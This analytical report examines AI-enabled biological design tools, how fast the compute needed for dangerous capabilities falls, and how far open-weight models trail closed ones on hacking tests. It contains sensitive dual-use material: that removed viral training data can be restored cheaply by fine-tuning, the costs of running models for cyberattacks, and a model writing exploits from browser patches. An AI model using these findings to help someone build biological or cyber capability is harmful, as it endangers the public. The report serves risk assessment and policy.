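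Designing a genome is harder than designing a protein. McCarty's *AI-Designed Phages* explains that a protein is a single self-contained chain, whereas even the simplest genome has several genes. These genes have to work together, and one wrong letter can stop a phage from functioning. King and colleagues generated thousands of candidate genomes, made nearly 300 of them in the laboratory and got 16 that worked. Some of the 16 outgrew the natural template in competition. A mixture of the designed phages also overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to the template, while a similar mixture of natural phages failed. This result matters for medicine because doctors hope to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

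The group was small but skilled, with members from bioengineering, chemical engineering, computer science and genetics. The team had to train the Evo models further on related phages before the models could produce the phage. It wrote its own gene-finding software because none of six widely used programs could find all 11 genes in the template. It also developed a new laboratory procedure for screening hundreds of designs.

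The eight researchers did not need several million dollars for pre-training because they built on existing models. This exception to the rule about large spenders differs from the one Pilz and colleagues noted. A small group can be the first to reach a capability that is expensive to build from scratch if a larger group has already done the expensive part and shared it.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to more dangerous viruses. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper from June 2026, records the concern that people could apply similar approaches to small viruses with pandemic potential. Phages are a favourable case because their genomes are very short and because researchers can check hundreds of them quickly and safely by adding them to bacteria, which they can't do with a virus that infects people. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, points out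 that as genomes get longer, the number of designs a team must build and screen rises much faster than the cost of the modelling.

### Leaving dangerous data out

The developers of both Evo models excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. As a result, Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses, and its output was effectively random when testers tried to make it produce these viruses' proteins, according to ScienceBlog. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins for the same reason.

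Maiwald and colleagues trained their models to test how well this safeguard works and how long it lasts. They compared models trained on viral proteins with otherwise identical models that were not. The models trained without viral data did worse on tasks involving viral proteins and about as well on everything else. The gap widened with model size, which is encouraging because larger models are more worrying.

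Further training on the missing kind of data undid the safeguard, restoring almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took less than $80 of chip time, under half a percent of the roughly $19,000 that the model would cost to train. The $80 excludes the cost of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant data are public. Performance was measured on scientific prediction tasks, and nobody has worked out how scores on such tasks translate into an ability to do harm.

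One of their findings supports controlling the data. A model that had not seen a particular family of viruses learned little about it from the others. If the holders of data on the most dangerous families restricted access, it would be harder to add the missing ability back to an open model. This could work for data that scientists have yet to collect, but it is too late for sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded.

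### How many tools are risky and open

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, created a Global Risk Index to try to measure how common risky tools are, which single cases such as MegaSyn and Evo can't show. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to automating experiments, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They picked out 57 of the most advanced and assessed what kinds of misuse each could assist, how mature it was and how easily people could get it, then combined these assessments into one score.

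RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", the level of highest concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that 61.5% of high-risk tools are fully open, which corresponds to 8 of the 13. It adds that only 3% of 375 surveyed biological tools had any safeguards.

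The 13 Red tools are 23% of a group that the researchers chose for being advanced, so the share among all 1,131 tools is probably much lower. Availability also seems to count towards the score. If so, open tools are more likely to be rated Red, and the 61.5% figure is partly a result of the method. RAND and CLTR judged what each tool could help with, but did not test whether anyone could use it to do harm. Zakaria recommends that evaluators now examine the priority tools in more depth.

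The index is stronger evidence about who builds these tools. The 57 advanced tools come from 24 countries, and most appeared in the 18 months before the study. Zakaria notes that many biological tools need only modest compute and open datasets. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* observes that a handful of companies make the leading language models, while biological tools come from many scattered research groups. GovAI also doubts that training compute is a good guide to a biological tool's risk. The table above gives some reason to agree, since its biological models differ in compute by a factor of more than 20,000.

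### From a design to a weapon

Turning a design into a weapon is still difficult. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, raised this objection to the MegaSyn work, telling Scientific American that in past programmes, things that seemed possible in theory often turned out not to be possible in practice. Making the substance or organism takes equipment and skills that people mostly learn in the laboratory. The designs themselves may also be poor. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that biological models are still limited in predicting how pathogens cause disease. In the phage work, about 94% of the designs failed, even though experts made and tested them under good conditions.

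The usual reply is that general-purpose AI models now help with the steps that specialised tools leave out. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, reports that AI agents in recent tests could choose suitable biological tools and carry out the first steps of running them. It warns that agents might also help a user imitate a restricted tool or restore an ability its developers had filtered out. Richard Moulange of CLTR told Transformer (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*) that he expects scientists to send their questions to an agent, which will call up a set of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers this lowering of barriers the most immediate risk.

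The reply is convincing for computer work. King and colleagues had to write their own gene-finding software, and a coding agent could now do much of that for a group without a programmer. The reply is less convincing for laboratory work, which someone still has to carry out even with a model's advice. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). She also described open-source biological tools and data as more concerning than those that companies keep to themselves.

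A small team can therefore build or adapt a design tool. Without experts, though, it would depend on a general-purpose model for much of the remaining work, and the rule about large spenders does apply to those models.

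## Estimates of how fast the required compute falls

The price of training GPT-2 may have fallen faster or slower than that of most models. Researchers who have compared many general-purpose models agree that the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls each year, but their estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose a capability costs $100 million in compute to build today. When will it cost $100,000, a tenth of what a crime syndicate in RAND's scheme can spend on one operation? The cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000. If algorithmic efficiency improves *g* times a year, and a dollar buys *h* times as many operations each year, the wait in years is

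ln 1,000 ÷ ln(*g* × *h*)

With *h* at 1.4, which matches the 30% yearly fall in hardware costs in the Stanford AI Index, the formula gives these waits:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly gain including hardware | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 14 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 28 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 84 | 1.6 |

If the cost fell only 2.5-fold a year, as GPT-2's has with hardware included, the wait would be 7.5 years. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate, estimates of the rate that differ twentyfold give waits that differ only threefold. That difference still matters to a government, which might manage to prepare in 4.8 years but probably not in 1.6. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, and they depend on the strong assumption that the rate stays constant through a thousandfold fall.

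### Fitting a curve to compute, time and performance

One way to estimate the rate is to fit an equation that links performance to compute and time across many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), did this with more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measured how well a model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a collection made up mostly of news articles. They started from a standard scaling law for loss:

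*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, *E* is the floor on loss, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective every year, so a model from year *t* behaves like an older one with *N* × e^(*nt*) parameters and *D* × e^(*dt*) tokens. The fit estimates the growth rates *n* and *d*. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two rates add together, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (*n* + *d*) years. For example, if progress made each token twice as effective every 12 months and each parameter twice as effective every 24 months, the required compute would halve every 8 months.

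Another estimate also found that the required compute halves roughly every eight months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. That is about a 3-fold fall per year, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

One reason for the wide interval is that newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell which of the two improved the loss. The estimate is also shaky over long periods. If the required compute halved at that rate from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, but Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data. For estimating the smallest capable group, the estimated rate matters less than their caution that the results are not compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one.

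The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the later stages, called post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length. Post-training has become much more important since 2023.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The other, more direct method is to pick a capability level, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through those models on a chart of compute against release date. The slope is the rate of catch-up progress, the factor by which the compute needed to match an already reached level falls each year.

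*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score fell for models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that averages ten benchmarks into one index, and drew a separate trend line for every five points on the index.

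The lines have very different slopes. The required compute fell 8.6-fold a year at 20 points, 210-fold at 25, 17-fold at 30 and about 30,000-fold at 45. The median across levels is 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, using weights he chose by judgement, and got 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The 30,000 figure is not a real rate of progress. The 45-point line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, and as Scher points out, nobody had made algorithms ten times better in that week. A line through a handful of models can easily be this steep if the first one used far more compute than it needed.

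As a check, Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released 7.5 months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10²³, an eleventh as many, and did better on the index's tests. At that pace, the required compute would fall about 47-fold a year. But part of the expense had moved from training the model to using it, because the newer model is a reasoning model. It used about seven times as many tokens to complete the tests, and running them cost roughly $38 instead of $3.40.

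When Scher's result appeared, one critic argued that it was due to two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which are widely thought to have made up for poor methods with sheer compute. Scher removed them and reran the analysis. The average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic also thought the method was unreliable because its results range from about 1 to many thousands, depending on choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher agreed that no single number deserves confidence but replied that even the lower results were mostly above the 3-fold rate he had believed before.

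Scher and the critic came closer to agreeing on benchmark tuning. Developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer model's score can overstate its ability. Scher accepted this as a limitation. He argued that the extra cost of running reasoning models hardly matters for catastrophic misuse, because the sums are small for a determined attacker. He cited a study in which AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. The critic thought running costs would matter on longer and more valuable tasks.

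For the year to September 2026, the critic forecast that the required compute would fall about 13-fold, and Scher forecast about 20-fold. Scher's overall estimate is also 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. They disagreed more about how far to trust the method than about the number, and both thought 3-fold was too low once post-training is included.

### A best guess across the studies

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess is that the required compute falls 10-fold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Across that interval, the wait in the $100 million example is 1.6 to 6.7 years.

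Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Across the studies he reviewed, the error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He and other colleagues estimated 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold a year using three different methods in a single 2025 paper. He also accepts researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that he fitted one of his curves as if every laboratory had equally good methods and data at a given date. Some laboratories are clearly ahead of others, and correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower, or faster.

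Ho is persuaded that the rate is still several-fold a year because different approaches and individual cases all point to at least that much. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From the scores of the GPT models in between, he calculates a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This comparison is cleaner than most, but it uses only one test and one company's models.

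Prices give another check. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running a benchmark at a given score between April 2024 and late 2025. The price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on questions in science and mathematics. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can offer as a service, so competition keeps profit margins thin. They then divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

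That figure covers the price of using a model, but a group also has to pay to train one. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The price of a new capability may therefore fall quickly at first and more slowly later. If so, a constant yearly rate would poorly predict the later part of the decline, from, say, $1 million to $100,000.

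### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The tables and formulas so far treat a better method as reducing the required compute by the same factor for everyone. Experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggest that the reduction is greater for large training runs. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared how much compute each needed. Their main comparison was between a modern transformer and an LSTM, the previous standard type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6.

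If the same trend held up to 10²³ operations, about a third of what GPT-3 needed, the total advantage of modern methods would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of it would come from the switch to the transformer and the discovery in 2022 that developers should train smaller models on more text. The other innovations tested help small and large runs about equally. Together they give less than a tenfold gain, according to the researchers' summary, *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, and make up under 10% of the total.

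The methods that reduce the compute a leading company needs by a factor of thousands might reduce what a hobbyist with a small budget needs by only a factor of six.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact. In Byrnes's thought experiment, the field switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its training runs until 2025. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the runs, so the method that Ho and colleagues used in 2024 would record years of steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had improved an algorithm. This kind of progress doesn't help a group that wants to rebuild last year's model, because that model was already a transformer.

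This argument is strong, but it rests on small experiments. They used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so the figure for 10²³ operations is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Ho adds in his review that AI models improved a good deal in the year before he wrote, while training compute grew little, so scale alone cannot explain the improvement.

The modded-nanogpt contest, in which training time fell 31-fold, is evidence that small runs can also gain a lot. Gundlach has since used the contest as a second source in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, because the entrants document every record. But some of the speedup came from keeping the chips busier, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations. Byrnes notes that this kind of saving is limited, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

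### Better text and better methods

A fitted curve can't show whether a newer model did better because of its design or because of the text it learned from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the two effects. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Because the training text varied, they couldn't compare the models by loss, so they scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

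Between 2019 and 2025, better training text reduced the compute required for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

The experiment's rate of 1.9 is far below Ho's guess of 10. The experiment left out post-training and private methods, and its training runs were tiny, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, a tenth of what AlphaFold took. But a small group working from scratch with public materials is in much the same position, so 1.9 may be more realistic for such a group than 10. In the $100 million example, a rate of 1.9 would mean a wait of about seven years.

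Byrnes reached a similar split for GPT-2 by rough estimation. He accounts for the roughly 600-fold fall in its price as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better text) = 600

He offers this as a plausibility check rather than a measurement, and says he is not an expert on training. Still, in both accounts, changes to the training text reduced the required compute more than changes to the algorithms did.

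Anyone can download the carefully filtered collections of web text that Patel and Han used, and so benefit from years of other people's work. The leading companies now also spend billions of dollars on their own data, including problems and worked answers that they pay experts to write. A follower can benefit from that data only if it leaks or if the follower can copy the behaviour of a model trained on it. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, because they can absorb a lot of mediocre text without harm. If so, better text would favour small training runs, unlike the transformer, which favours large ones.

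### Progress at the frontier

Catch-up progress concerns capability levels that someone has already reached, while frontier progress is the rate at which the best models improve. Either can change without the other. Followers can learn from the leaders' results, but the leaders have the most compute and any methods they have kept secret.

Measuring efficiency at the frontier requires estimating how well last year's methods would have done with this year's compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how companies probably calculate this. In the example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It works out from smaller test runs that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 ×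 10²⁵), or about 3.3-fold.

Part of that gain exists only because the new run was larger. When both sets of methods are compared at 10²⁵ operations, the gain in Davidson's example is 2.5-fold. Scale dependence therefore inflates the result only slightly over a single year, but it can do so enormously over a decade, as in the comparison between the LSTM and the transformer.

Outsiders rarely see the figures for such a calculation, but OpenAI released some of them in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own code that the models were not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026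 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A lower loss can come from better methods or from a bigger training run, and a bigger run doesn't help a group that can't afford one, so the steeper curve doesn't show that the compute required for dangerous capabilities is falling seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum user gw, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, with plenty of spare compute. On that account, the steep part of the curve is mostly the company making up for lost time. This seems at least as likely as a lasting change of pace, and a few more models should settle it.

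The measurements may also be inaccurate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits it tested on only a small amount of text, but doubts that this explains the bend in the curve.

Pre-training loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's own, and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability.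 Mowshowitz infers from the flat part of the curve that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pre-training.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), measured how much models improve in ways that pre-training loss does not capture. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each model's capability score from its pre-training loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall.

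Perhaps half of recent progress in open models has come from something other than better prediction of text. That half may matter more for small groups, because turning an existing model into a reasoning model can cost little, as it did for DeepSeek's R1. This advantage may not last, since developers are putting more and more compute into reinforcement learning.

### Why the estimates disagree

Even the similar estimates measure different things. Byrnes lists three: the 8-month halving time, a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about 4-fold a year, and the 3-fold a year in *The Price of Progress*. The first measures the compute needed to predict text, and the third measures the price of running a finished model. Byrnes thinks Amodei's figure includes some double-counting, because Amodei may have counted the work of keeping ever larger clusters of chips busy as algorithmic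 progress, when that work already shows up as growth in compute.

The higher estimates differ from the lower ones partly in what they count as a model's training compute. Scher and Epoch AI generally count only pre-training. By this measure, a model that learned from a stronger model's outputs seems to have needed very little compute, because the stronger model's compute isn't counted. In 2025, Ho and his colleagues tried to exclude such models from their main estimate. Scher deliberately includes them, arguing that followers will use whatever models exist.

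Errors in the data also inflate the estimated rate. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so most of the figures are outside estimates, and drawing a line through the lowest-compute model at each date selects for models whose compute has been underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year until he found mistakes in the figures for a couple of models.

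Scher's choice to include models that learned from other models makes sense if the question is how soon a dangerous capability will reach more people, since nobody trying to build one would refuse help from a better model. It also means that the estimates apply to different groups. If a group trains everything itself with public methods, the compute it needs probably falls by a factor of two or three each year. The factors of 10 or 20 are more plausible for a group that can query a stronger model or download one.

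## How far freely downloadable models trail the best ones

If a capability costs $100 million to train today, a group that trains its own model may have to wait two to seven years for the cost to fall to $100,000. A group that downloads a model only has to wait until a company publishes the weights of one with that capability. The best open-weight models trail the best models overall by four to seven months, according to most measurements from 2026.

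### Measuring a lag

Suppose a chart plots AI models' scores against their release dates, with one line through the best models overall and another through the best open-weight models. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in ability on a given date. The horizontal distance is the lag, or how long open-weight models take to match the score of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private).

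Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it found that freely downloadable models had trailed the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months), a figure usually rounded to three. At times there was no lag. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

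Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. An open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the lag rose to six months. The more lenient rule is probably better for a government that wants to know how soon a dangerous capability could have spread. The rise from 3.5 to four months is poor evidence that open models are falling further behind, because it is well within the margin of error and the two estimates used slightly different procedures.

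### The lag on cyberattacks

The lag in skills that matter for harm can be longer or shorter than a general index suggests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with earlier closed models.

The first set of tests has 70 tasks, each needing one kind of skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest eight need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro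 matched a model five months older.

The institute's other tests are simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model even in its own time. The seven-month figure therefore applies only to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models.

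The lag is probably longer partly because small differences add up over many steps. If each step succeeds or fails independently and a model can't retry, one that gets 98% of steps right completes all 32 about half the time, and one that gets 95% right completes them about a fifth of the time. A test of single steps would barely separate the two. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks that need several correct answers in a row and also found that the biggest spenders keep an advantage longer when a task needs more answers. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and treats the ranges as weaker evidence. The ranges also have no defenders, so they show little about attacks on well-protected networks.

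AISI's earlier, internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months. The gap had since narrowed, but the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 trailed the closed models by 6 to 7 months on a cyber version of the index in October. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the gap may not have grown, but there is no sign that it kept narrowing.

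Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks they can complete (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). On 291 tasks, open models trailed the best closed ones by 5.7 months. The length of task that the best models can handle has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models can handle tasks about half as long.

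### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 independently and reached similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

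CAISI uses a method from human exams, called item response theory. Every model has an ability θ and every question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI used 15 benchmarks to estimate the abilities of 35 models. In its method, a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly when the model's ability equals the question's difficulty. The method can place models on one scale even if they were given different tests.

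| Date of finding | Measured by | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, 2023–2025 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6–10 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, January–May 2026 | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, narrow tasks | 4–5 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | Just under 7 for GLM-5.2 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability | 6 |
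| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research | Hacking, by length of task | 5.7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 |

### Tuned tests and unreleased models

Most of these figures probably understate the lag. Epoch's researchers note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

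A single high ranking is even less reliable. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web pages, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). But AKE Group's *China* (2026) ranks it third on several broader measures, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers of closed models do not always release their best ones, and outsiders can only measure the models they can test. If a company uses a stronger model internally for three months before releasing it, downloadable models trail the best existing model by three months more than they trail the best one on sale. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of compute leaves their country about two years behind the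 United States. That estimate is far longer than any of the benchmark lags.

A smaller error runs in the other direction. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its software to get the best out of each one. A criminal group with one model and a lot of time would do that tuning.

### What it takes to run an open model

Anyone who downloads a leading open model still needs a computer with enough memory to hold it. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a 2026 news item. It uses only 40 billion of them for any one token, but all of them must be in memory because the next token may need different ones. CAISI used rented data-centre chips to run a version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights fill about 750 gigabytes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1.5 terabytes even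 at roughly half a byte each.

GLM-5.2 takes up about 410 gigabytes when compressed in the same way, with some loss of quality. That fits on one machine with eight H100s, which together hold 640 gigabytes. At Karpathy's 2026 price of $24 an hour for such a machine, the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur would rent it for about 40 hours.

Paying a company to run the model is cheaper still for small jobs. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with V4-Pro. An attacker who wants to avoid a hosted service's logs would still have to rent or buy a machine to run the model.

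Realistic attacks cost more than test questions. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An amateur on RAND's scale could afford one such attack, though the Epoch researchers who set up the work are not amateurs.

### Models for a single graphics card

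Smaller open models can run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model able to run on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the world's best model of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on a combined index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a rating based on users choosing between pairs of answers. Epoch warns that small models are especially likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the practical lag may be longer.

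Memory sets the limit here too. The card has 29.8 gibibytes (a unit about 7% larger than a gigabyte), and a 40-billion-parameter model roughly fills it:

20.1 (weights) + 6.6 (the text in progress) + 2 (other software) = 28.7

This assumes that the model handles about 8,000 tokens at a time. Reasoning models often write 20,000, which take up about 15 gibibytes of memory. That leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters, unless the user compresses the token data as well. Home hardware is therefore less suitable for long, difficult tasks than the 6-to-12-month figure suggests.

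The model size needed to average 35% across six tests fell about tenfold in a year, according to *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND paper that used public leaderboard scores for more than 5,000 open models. Epoch reports that the leaderboard stopped taking results in early 2025, so the figure probably describes 2024 better than 2025. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%.

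Puri then estimated the computing needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images, basing their scale on past campaigns. Most could run on a single V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, or on a high-end Apple desktop. Ten second-hand V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars in total, would cover even the highest estimates. Puri assumed that models below 30 billion parameters are good enough, which he acknowledges nobody has fully shown. Individuals could already cause these harms, and his estimates don't extend to finding new vulnerabilities or helping with a biological weapon, where a model's ability is more likely to be the obstacle.

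### Whether cheap models are converging on the best

At first sight a lag of a few months seems to confirm the prediction in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers on a constant budget will come close to the biggest spenders. But the prediction is about the vertical distance on the chart. The horizontal distance grows. Gundlach and colleagues assume that shared progress in chips and algorithms multiplies everyone's effective compute by about 3.9 a year. The large developer also spends 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 3.9 × 3.6 ≈ 14-fold. The compute that the small developer has after *t* years is what the large one had after

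*t* × ln 3.9 ÷ ln 14 ≈ 0.52 *t*

After ten years the small developer is nearly five years behind, even if the difference in loss is slight. A lag that stays at a few months means that the companies publishing weights, unlike the small developer, must be raising their spending, learning from the leaders, or both. One of them, Z.ai, was worth about $65 billion in July 2026.

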